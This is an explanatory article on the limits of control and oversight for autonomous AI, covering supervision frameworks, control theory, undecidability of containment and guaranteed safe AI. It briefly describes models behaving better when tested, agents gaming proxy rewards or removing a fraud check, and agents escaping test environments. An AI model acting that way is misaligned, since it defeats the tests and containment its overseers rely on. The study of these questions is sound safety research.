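# The limits of control and oversight for autonomous AI systems with unknown risks

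## What control and oversight are, and what is claimed about their limits

Control and oversight are how people keep an automated system's behaviour acceptable. People limit what the system can do, watch it while it runs, stop it when it goes wrong and repair the damage afterwards. Engineers used these measures on autopilots and factory robots long before anyone used them on artificial intelligence (AI). The measures matter more now because of AI agents, which are programs that take a goal in ordinary language, work out a plan and carry it out on other computer systems without a person approving each action.

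Laws and official guidance rely heavily on control and oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes human oversight, interruptibility and runtime assurance (checks on an agent while it operates) among its principles for agents. The reliability of these measures is disputed. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that people can count on them only for limited, well-understood systems, but that they are still worth having wherever someone can identify a risk and act on it. In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a post about the paper, David Manheim says more bluntly that developers have not put meaningful oversight in place where it is possible, and that in many cases it is not possible.

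### Control, oversight and supervision

People use "control" and "oversight" loosely. In a 2017 study of company boards, Cullen and Brennan found definitions that treated control, monitoring and oversight as the same thing. To distinguish control from oversight, Manheim and Homewood use a grid that Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum drew up for autonomous weapons in 2021. The grid classifies what people do by time (before, during or after deployment) and by layer (the technical system, the staff and procedures around it, or governance, which means policy and senior management).

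Manheim and Homewood define control as technical and staff measures taken before or during deployment. Oversight covers anything at the level of governance and anything done after the fact, so control fills four of the nine cells and oversight fills five. Control prevents failures, while oversight mostly detects or repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering a control. For example, an inspector who finds a worn cable in a lift prevents an accident only if somebody then takes the lift out of service. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" for control and oversight together.

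A supermarket's self-checkout area has nearly all the types of control and oversight. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the till stops until an attendant confirms the customer's age. The attendant is a human in the loop, and this is control because the sale cannot go ahead without approval. The attendant is also a human on the loop, watching eight tills that run by themselves and able to step in at any of them. In the evening, a manager reviews the day's records as a human after the loop.

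Watching the eight tills is active oversight, since a person follows the system as it runs. It doesn't fit neatly on the grid, because the watching happens during operation, but Manheim and Homewood count it as oversight because the watcher exercises control only when stepping in. Passive oversight needs no steady attention. For example, a scale under the bags turns on a light when the weight does not match the bill, and someone looks only when the light comes on. If the attendant corrects the bill before the customer pays, the oversight is preventive, and it works because the attendant can lock the till. If the shop gives a refund a week later, the oversight is remedial. If the shop only counts its wrong bills each month and reports the figure to the manufacturer, it neither prevents nor corrects any of them, and Manheim and Homewood call this non-reactive oversight. They still value it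 because it gives managers a motive to reduce errors, helps a firm avoid repeating them and warns other firms.

These labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a person inspects the finished products on a factory line, one can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine, or describe the line and inspector as a single system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, as long as management states clearly how the supervision works and what it is for. The label also doesn't show whether the arrangement achieves anything. Some designs include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement, and Koulu, writing on EU policy in 2020, warned that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell".

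### What Manheim and Homewood conclude

Manheim and Homewood are hopeful about "the better management of limited and well-understood systems" and about dealing with manageable classes of risk, but they advise caution about other systems. They say that many proposed kinds of autonomous system would pose "unknown-unknown risks", and they warn against assuming that supervision is "a viable risk-mitigation strategy" for these systems, let alone that it is enough to make them safe. Their position amounts to three claims, which call for different kinds of evidence.

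One claim is that supervision can work for systems with a bounded range of action, known ways of failing and a state that people can observe. This can be tested using ordinary records. Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman (2020), in *Making Healthcare Safer III*, describe an Australian study by Wiseman and colleagues of errors in giving patients medication. The error rate fell from 16.6% to 8.1% after pharmacists had to annotate medication charts, and then to 3.9% after the adoption of drug pumps with built-in dose limits. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same years may account for part of the fall, but it is clear what to count and anyone can repeat the measurement.

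Another claim is that supervision is not sufficient for systems outside that class. For a given system, one route to serious harm that the safeguards leave open is enough to establish this. Fair cases are difficult to choose, because a safeguard may have failed only because it was badly run. Supporting the general claim requires evidence of harm despite competent supervision, or a reason why no available form of supervision could have prevented it.

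The boldest claim is that supervision may not be viable at all for many proposed future systems. This is a stronger claim than that supervision is insufficient. A seat belt is insufficient to keep a driver alive but still well worth wearing, whereas a measure that is not viable would not lower the risk enough to justify relying on it. Nobody can measure this in systems that do not yet exist, so the case has to rest on what supervision requires and whether such systems would meet those requirements. Manheim and Homewood reviewed literature and built a framework, but ran no experiments. Their wording ("advise caution", "many classes", "proposed") fits that kind of support and should not be read as a proof that supervision is impossible.

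They also say explicitly that oversight and control are useful. A company could accept all three claims and, without contradicting them, put safeguards on an AI agent against every failure it can identify. But it could not treat those safeguards as evidence about any others.

John McDermid, a professor of engineering, writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that human control is always possible. He argues that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill, but that where they lack these they can build in an automatic off switch, have the system carry on until it reaches a state of minimum risk, or decide not to deploy it. The last option is always open. Manheim and Homewood agree that some applications may raise the question of whether anyone should build them, so much of the disagreement is over whether choosing not to build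 or deploy a system counts as "control". McDermid also states a point that their conclusion leaves implicit, that the less a person can do while the system runs, the more confidence people need in it beforehand.

The idea that restriction has limits is older than either text. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in 1948 on the idea that control is communication and feedback that steer a system towards a goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI far more capable than people. He distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* explains. *Superintelligence 20* summarises his view that capability control was a short-term measure. Developers would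 at some point have to give the AI the right aims, and restrictions could only supplement that. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that engineers would simply reprogram any AI whose decisions displeased them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) described it as generally agreed that capability control is temporary at best. Manheim and Homewood's argument starts from the ordinary conditions that any supervisor has to meet, and does not require superintelligence.

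### Known risks, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Much of the conclusion depends on what "unknown-unknown risks" means. A known risk is one that people have named and understand well enough to plan for. For example, a customer-service chatbot may promise a discount that company policy does not allow, as Air Canada's did in a case that Chin and colleagues cite. A firm can count such promises, write a rule against them and check replies against the rule.

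A known unknown is a risk that people have identified but whose likelihood and workings nobody understands. An example is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which could lead it to behave better in the test than in use. Meta's 2026 safety policy lists this ability among those that could contribute to a loss of control, according to Chin and colleagues. Developers can look for it, but they cannot say with confidence how far it will distort the next model's test results.

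An unknown unknown is a way of failing that nobody has thought of, so nobody has designed a safeguard for it. Examples can only be given after the fact. In *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, Manheim points to failures that the public brought to developers' attention, including one in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The example is imperfect, because every developer already knew that chatbots can produce extremist text, though nobody had anticipated this particular form of it. Most real surprises are probably like this, new variations on a familiar kind of failure, which leaves some hope that a general safeguard will catch them.

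Still, a safeguard catches an unforeseen failure only by luck or because it is very broad. Manheim and Homewood write that the most advanced systems might fail in such ways, which challenges the premise that anyone can identify the risks in advance. They add that one firm may have already seen a failure that another has never considered, so developers should at least keep track of the risks that other firms report.

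### A drug pump and a coding agent

Two systems illustrate the argument. The first is the infusion pump, a hospital device that delivers fluids or medicines into a patient at a set rate. Many newer pumps hold a drug library, a list of medicines with the permitted doses and flow rates for each. Hall and colleagues explain that a dose outside the expected range triggers a "soft stop", which a nurse can override, and a dose outside the hospital's fixed range triggers a "hard stop", which blocks the infusion until somebody reprograms the pump. The pump chooses nothing beyond what staff enter, so it is hardly autonomous and makes a good example of a limited, well-understood system.

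An AI coding agent can write software and deploy it across a company's systems. If a manager asks it to make the billing page faster, the agent decides which files to change, changes them, runs tests and deploys the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue it, and that a small mistake can spread because agents move fast and can act across many systems at once.

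| | Infusion pump with fixed dose limits | Agent that writes and deploys code |
|---|---|---|
| Range of action | Delivers fluid to one patient | Changes any system that its permissions reach |
| Known failures | A long, fairly stable list: wrong rate, skipped drug library, faulty equipment | A partial list: deleted files, altered data, outages. Each newly connected system can add more |
| Observability | The display shows rate and volume | Logs can record each edit, but often not what the edit will do elsewhere |
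| Speed | Usually minutes or hours | Often seconds per action, with many actions in a row |
| Reversibility | Staff can stop the flow but cannot take a drug back out of the blood | Engineers can restore old code but cannot recall leaked data |

A well-understood system can still be unsafe. Hall and colleagues write that the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and that manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. Even with smart pumps, one study found some kind of discrepancy in 67% of the infusions it examined. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert 63* describes a typical accident, in which somebody on a busy ward programs a pump outside the drug library, types the wrong flow rate and seriously injures the patient. Infusion pumps are well understood in the sense that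 hospitals can describe such accidents, count them and work on preventing them.

For the coding agent, the first problem is observability. Software tests can check a change, and in some cases a mathematical proof can guarantee it. But Manheim and Homewood hold that real-time oversight of AI-written changes to complex software is not meaningful, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. Volume makes this worse, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. The consequences can also be widespread. Chin and colleagues mention AI agents that inadvertently shut down parts of Amazon's cloud service while working on its code, which disrupted communications around the world.

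The pump's errors, though, may well be harder to reverse. A company with good backups can undo most of what a coding agent does to its files if someone notices the damage, while a hospital has minutes at best to counter an overdose. So the pump is not simply the easier system to control, even though its designers can specify nearly everything in advance.

### Five steps, and what happens when one breaks

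To deal with a failure in either system, supervisors have to define what the system may do, detect any departure from that, understand it, intervene in time and repair any harm they did not prevent.

The hospital's pharmacists define the pump's limits drug by drug. A company can bar its coding agent from certain databases, but software cannot check the rule "do not break anything". When nobody can write the limits down, the only substitute Manheim and Homewood allow is a person who judges on the spot what is acceptable. That person has to be present and competent every time.

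They call detection the *sine qua non* of oversight, and it can fail even when there is plenty of data. They cite predictive policing software, which directs patrols to places where it predicts crime. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so the new records appear to confirm the forecast and hide its error.

After an alarm, reviewers need to understand the problem before they can decide what to do. Manheim and Homewood say reviewers miss failures either because they are fallible or because they lack the knowledge to recognise the failure. A second reviewer helps against ordinary fallibility, but hiring more people to read the coding agent's output does not help if they all lack the same knowledge.

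Intervention can work only if the time needed to detect an error, understand it and act on it is shorter than the time to harm, which is the interval between the error and the point at which nobody can prevent the damage. In a car's fuel injection system, that interval is too short for any person to intervene, so engineers rely entirely on automatic control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a human reviewer must also have good enough evidence to judge by, the power to step in and some way to alter the result, and approval without these is largely a formality.

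Whether harm can be repaired depends on the kind of harm. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it discovers the fraud soon enough. A company that discovers a leak of customer records can apologise and change its passwords, but the records stay public.

Each step depends on the one before it, so one failure can undo good work in all the others. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole sequence succeeds about 77% of the time. If four steps are perfect but detection works only one time in ten, the sequence also works one time in ten, and a faster off switch doesn't help. Manheim and Homewood suggest this kind of multiplication as a simple measure of effectiveness. Chin and colleagues reach a similar picture from cybernetics. They argue that control requires the ability to set goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity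 to cope with whatever disturbs the system, and parts whose goals agree with those of the whole. They then describe how control is lost when each of these conditions fails.

The chain is a simplification, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, since good repair can make up for late intervention, as with the bank. Missed detection is much harder to make up for, because intervention and repair both depend on it. Only a limit that makes the harmful action impossible from the start, like the pump's hard stop, works without anybody noticing a failure, and to set such a limit somebody must know beforehand which actions to rule out.

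## Limits set before a system runs

The infusion pump's hard stop works without anybody watching because engineers and pharmacists worked out the limit beforehand. This kind of advance control usually takes three steps. Engineers build a model that predicts how the system will respond, use it to define a safe range, and then add a device or program that automatically keeps the system inside that range.

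A hot-water boiler shows why the model matters. Suppose the water must not exceed 90°C, and leftover heat raises its temperature by up to 6 degrees after the burner shuts off. An engineer who knows about the leftover heat sets the thermostat to cut the burner at 84°C. One who doesn't may set it to 90°C to match the limit, and the water could then reach 96°C and scald somebody.

Manheim and Homewood write that strict limits enforced by a program are often a simple solution in narrow applications. But such limits are enough without a person watching only if engineers have a formal description of every relevant system and every situation in which the limits must apply. Designers of fuel injectors routinely produce such descriptions, but it is much less clear that anyone could produce one for an AI agent that writes and deploys code.

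### What inputs can reach and sensors can see

Manheim and Homewood base part of their case on control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. They cite Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work to argue that control depends on a known system and enough feedback. Kalman also devised a test for whether a given system can be controlled at all.

The test describes the system at each moment by a list of n numbers, called its state, x. In the simplest case the next state depends on the present state and on the operator's input, u, by a fixed rule:

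x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes how the input acts on it. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. Kalman showed that this is true exactly when the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, ..., A^(n−1)B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B gives the direction in which an input pushes the system at once, AB gives the direction of that push one step later, and so on.

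For example, a two-state system with A = diag(1, 2) and B = (1, 0) fails the test, because AB = (1, 0) is the same as B and the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1 instead of 2. The first state follows x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t) and the second follows x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t). The second state doubles at every step, so if it starts at 0.001, it passes 1 after ten steps and 1,000 after twenty. A stronger motor or a quicker operator makes no difference, because the input affects only the first state. Chin and colleagues list this kind of limited "reach" among the ways a controller can lack the capacity to cope with disturbances.

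The remedy is to rebuild the system so that the input also acts on the second state variable. Then B = (1, 1), AB = (1, 2), and the rank is 2. From the state (0, 1), an input of −4 followed by an input of 4 brings both variables to zero.

A system can fail Kalman's test and still be safe, because the danger comes from a part that grows and that the controls cannot affect. If the second state halved at each step instead of doubling, it would shrink towards zero without any control, and engineers would call the system stabilisable.

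Observability is the matching condition for what people can see. If a sensor reports y = Cx, an engineer can work out the full state from a series of readings exactly when the rows C, CA, ..., CA^(n−1) together have rank n. A sensor that reads only the first state has C = (1, 0), which gives rank 1, and its reading can stay constant while the second state doubles. A sensor that reports only the sum of the two states has C = (1, 1), which gives rank 2. If nobody applies an input, the sum rises between two readings by the value of the second state, so an engineer can work out both states from two readings.

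The comparison is loose because nobody can write down A and B for a coding agent, but the same two failures can occur. If the agent's change sets off an outage at a supplier, the company may be unable to act on the supplier's machines and may have no log of what happened there.

### How much has to be known

The claim that control needs a known system is too strong if taken literally. Manheim and Homewood also cite a 1974 paper in which Ching-Tai Lin showed that engineers can usually determine whether a system is controllable if they know which variables influence which, even if they don't know how strongly.

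Robust control is the branch of control theory that deals with systems whose parameters are not known exactly. Suppose a system has one state and follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where the designer knows only that a lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Without control, the state grows in size by at least half at each step. The rule u = −2x makes the next state (a − 2)x. Since a − 2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the state at least halves in size at each step for any a in this range. But if a could lie anywhere between 0 and 4, the same rule could let the state double in size. No other rule of the form u = −kx would guarantee that the state shrinks either, because it shrinks only if a is within 1 of k.

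Adaptive control requires less prior knowledge of a. The controller estimates a while the system runs, by comparing the new state with the old state and the input, and adjusts its rule to match. The designer must still have the right form of equation, a must not change faster than the controller can estimate it, and the system must survive the first few steps. If a might be 100, the state can grow a hundredfold before the controller has an estimate.

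Designers can control a system despite a good deal of ignorance, as long as they know a bound on what is unknown. Manheim and Homewood come close to this view when they say that designing controls will be impossible if the context changes or if nobody constrains the scope of action. Control can still work in a changing context, as a thermostat does in changing weather, but the changes have to stay within limits that the designer allowed for.

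An open-ended AI agent's direct actions often have a known bound, because the agent acts through a list of tools that a company can keep short. The consequences of those actions usually don't, since an agent that can send emails can bring about anything the recipients might do in response. The system also changes as developers replace the model or connect new tools, so a bound set earlier may no longer apply.

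Robust control suits AI agents in one respect, because the designer prepares for the worst case inside the bound and does not have to predict what will happen there. Designers therefore do not need to understand an agent's aims if they can set the bound tightly enough that even its worst choice would be tolerable.

### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is a computing environment where a program can run without touching anything outside it. Permissions set finer limits, such as which files an agent can read or how much it can spend. Both limit what an open-ended agent can do directly. If a company lets the agent work on a copy of its customer database, the agent can destroy the copy but not the original.

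A good boundary holds even if the agent misbehaves. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof that the software layer around one kind of agent obeys its policy whatever the AI model inside does, as long as every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through that layer. Real installations may not meet such a condition. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of their test environments.

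Tighter limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot reach the billing system, for example, cannot speed up the billing page. But permission to edit the billing code allows disastrous changes as well as good ones, so somebody needs a further rule to separate the two.

Rules about single actions may not make the overall result safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents built on language models, describes a study in which safeguards intercepted up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, but this did not result in safely completed tasks. Only that study measured the gap directly, though two later benchmarks showed a similar pattern in other fields.

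### Rules that miss what people meant

A specification is a precise statement of what a system may do or must achieve. Engineers routinely write specifications, such as that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay inside a given region. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), specifications become harder to write as systems operate in more general and open-ended settings.

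One example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, so applying the rule requires a very detailed model of the world. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that requires extracting beliefs from a network that nobody can read reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

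The usual way around this is to use a proxy, something measurable that normally goes along with what people want. Proxies tend to fail when a system optimises for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) mentions game-playing agents whose designers wanted them to finish the game and rewarded them for points. The score is a fair measure for ordinary players, who raise it by playing well, but an agent may find a trick that earns more points than finishing. Similarly, a coding agent told to cut the billing page's loading time might remove a slow fraud check. The better a system is at searching for options, the more likely it is to find ones that satisfy the proxy but not its purpose, so a more capable agent needs a more accurate specification.

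Developers can also try to learn the specification from people's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data cannot determine what people want, even in unlimited amounts. A driver who always takes the coast road may love the view or hate the motorway toll, and the record of journeys is the same in both cases.

AI models can now translate ordinary language into formal rules, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that the rules often have the wrong meaning. In PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, 96.1% of translations were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. In linear temporal logic, which expresses rules such as "never deploy before testing", 44.4% to 86.1% had the right meaning, depending on how the translator handled ambiguity. When a translation is wrong, even a perfect checker will confirm only that the agent obeys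 the wrong rule, and the company may feel safer than it did without a proof.

The gap is narrower where the outcome is physical and clear. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise every pedestrian. In such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend writing the specification for the whole system rather than for each AI component.

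### Why no program can check every other program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) assumes, roughly, that developers have solved all these problems and written down a perfect definition of harm. It proves that even then, no procedure could examine every possible AI program before it runs and determine whether it will harm people.

Their proof relies on Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. In outline, if such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.

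Alfonseca and colleagues then reason as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out an explicitly harmful action.
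3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful action. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). Its answer also settles whether T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a short program that tests the even numbers above 2 one after another and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper came out in November 2026, holds that no such number exists. To certify that the program will never open the safe, a checker would have to prove the conjecture.

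Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to a superintelligent AI by assuming that the AI could run any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. They also invoke Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general procedure can decide whether a program is harmful or whether it is intelligent.

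### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people may still be able to verify a particular program, such as one that prints the date and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They object that those restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but this is a judgement about usefulness and does not follow from the theorem.

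The proof also concerns predicting harm, not blocking it. In its set-up, the harmful action is a single, labelled operation. A guard that blocked this operation whenever a program reached it would contain HaltHarm perfectly, without having to determine whether T stops. Pérez-Acle makes this difference precise. For a ban such as "never open the safe", somebody who watches long enough can confirm every violation, but no system of finite evidence can clear every safe program. If the rule is instead that a program must never let its published output depend on a secret, or must eventually answer every request, there is no general way to confirm either compliance or violation. Outside a mathematical model, harm seldom comes as a labelled operation, so a guard needs a list of things to block, and writing that list raises the same difficulty as writing specifications.

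A time limit makes the check possible, because a checker can run the program for that long and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, any checker that is always correct must run for about as long as the limit.

The most practical solution is a cautious checker, which accepts only what it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking an AI's actions when they would do harm and allowing them otherwise, and the requirement to allow every harmless action makes containment impossible. A checker that refuses everything is safe and easy to write, but a useful one has to accept some harmless actions, even though it can't accept them all. Many programming languages have a type checker, for instance, which rejects any program that might mix up numbers and text, including some that would have run without trouble. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper needs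 only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The list can include or leave out any other case.

Experiments can measure how many good programs a cautious checker rejects. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about ordinary software. An AI might have some reason to write code that a checker misjudges, but a checker that requires a proof of safety would reject such code. The remaining risk is that the agent needs to do many things nobody can prove safe, and that its owners get tired of refusals and relax the rule.

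### The claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes well beyond the halting problem. He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any method, and that anyone who disagrees has the burden of proof. He distinguishes several meanings of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, which is dangerous. Under delegated control, the car decides for itself what is best for the passenger and acts without waiting for an order, which leaves the passenger with no control. He adds that explicit control leads to a paradox, because a machine given the order "Disobey!" cannot obey it without disobeying.

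Anyone who has managed people will recognise the trade-off between obedience and judgement. The paradox is less convincing, because a machine that reports a contradictory order and waits for a better one is under control in every sense that an operator cares about. The thesis also depends heavily on the word "fully". Nobody has full control of a passenger aircraft in a storm, but aviation can still be safe enough to use.

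A 2023 survey by Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy collects impossibility results that bear on AI and sorts them by mechanism. Some are deductive, like the halting problem. Others arise because two systems look identical from outside, because past data cannot settle future behaviour, because two goals conflict, or because a computation would take too long. Manheim and Homewood cite the survey for the view that robust control of the most advanced AI may be fundamentally impossible, but themselves say it is "far from clear" whether anyone can ever achieve it. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that some of the theorems are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit where they apply.

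Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI. They argue that developers should therefore build AIs from a small set of components with proven properties, combined only by operations that preserve those properties, rather than build arbitrary AIs and try to align them afterwards. This yields an infinite family of systems that are provably aligned with a given "judge", a function that approves or rejects each output.

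They also want every AI to provably halt. An ordinary neural network already does, since it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input has L bits, a computer could in principle determine whether the network is aligned by testing all 2^L possible inputs. Putting the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, can remove the guarantee that it halts, but a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps restores it.

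Halting makes verification possible in principle, but often not in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable size for the search, yet a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years. They also propose running the judge on each output and replacing anything it rejects with a safe default, which takes less computation. This works if the judge is reliable and the default is safe. They acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty and that guaranteed halting does not guarantee alignment.

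Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that proofs about a fixed, finite system do not carry over to one that rewrites itself. No algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. The paper concludes that only narrow systems whose behavior has stopped changing can receive lasting certification. But the theorem again rules out only a method that works for every system. A developer can still demand a new proof for each new version and refuse any version without one, though this slows updates.

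Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AIs cannot supervise one another in an endless chain, since an adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs supervising. This argument leaves out the fact that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however clever the system that produced it.

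### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called "guaranteed safe AI". They started from the premise that testing alone cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compared AI with bridge building. About 25% of American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

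The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine its proposed actions instead of its inner workings.

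For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the roads, the weather and the possible behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of traffic rules. Software in the car would continually check whether conditions still matched the model. If they didn't, a simpler backup controller would take over and follow a smaller set of essential rules. The car needs a backup because switching off its controller on a motorway would be dangerous.

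The weak point is the world model, as critics soon pointed out. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to the model, since someone must still show that it matches reality. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail. By one analysis, however, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. The proof did not cover other risks, such as a defective transistor or the landing itself.

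Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also gave a formula for the effect of errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. These are lower bounds, and the true probabilities may be much higher. But for an agent that takes many actions a minute, even a strong guarantee would become weak within an afternoon.

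This is why Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* emphasizes short time horizons and deliberately cautious models. A model can predict that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees instead of predicting that it will reach 43, and if that bound is true, a proof that relies on it will hold. Ammann also describes a design in which the verifier has to show only that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a condition from which the backup controller can recover, not that the main AI is safe indefinitely. This is a form of robust control, because it relies on a known bound instead of exact knowledge.

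The two sides disagreed about what it would take to guarantee that synthetic DNA is safe. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people means simulating an entire human body for years, when researchers in 2022 could simulate only a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann answered that a guarantee doesn't need such a prediction, because a conservative test could reject any sequence that might let a virus enter human cells, even if it also rejected some useful medicines. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposed a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The approved list is by far the easiest of these to verify, but it excludes every sequence the board hasn't considered. Ammann's test permits more, but it covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had pointed out that there are many.

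Replying to Dickson, Omohundro argued that systems should be designed so that their safety can be verified, much as Melo and colleagues recommend. Hatfield-Dodds objected, also in a comment on Ammann's post, that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but advanced AI in general when they argue for the method's importance. Ammann, however, states clearly that the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Ammann, one of the method's leading advocates, therefore agrees with Manheim and Homewood about where advance control works.

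### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of these ideas is the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024. Its original plan included a specialised AI that would work inside the three-part scheme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, dropped the specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have most of the necessary skills. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

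By May 2026, when Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who by then directed the programme, also wrote that a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims first at cybersecurity, with physical systems such as energy and transport to follow as the tools mature. An earlier American military project is a good precedent for starting with software, because its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The obstacle was the human labour each proof required, but AI can now do much of that work.

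As proofs become easier to produce, the other two parts of the scheme matter more. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine these with particular care. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no method that was sound (never approving something unsafe), complete (never rejecting something safe) and able to handle large systems. A developer who insists on soundness therefore has to accept that the method will sometimes reject something safe, or use it only on small systems.

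World models need further work. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that learn a model of their surroundings along with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse. Earlier work showed that the error in such a simplification can be measured, which would supply the known bound that robust control needs. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction does not make a model safe to act on, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. A car's model might forecast traffic correctly on nearly every day of the year but fail in a snowstorm, when the car most depends on it.

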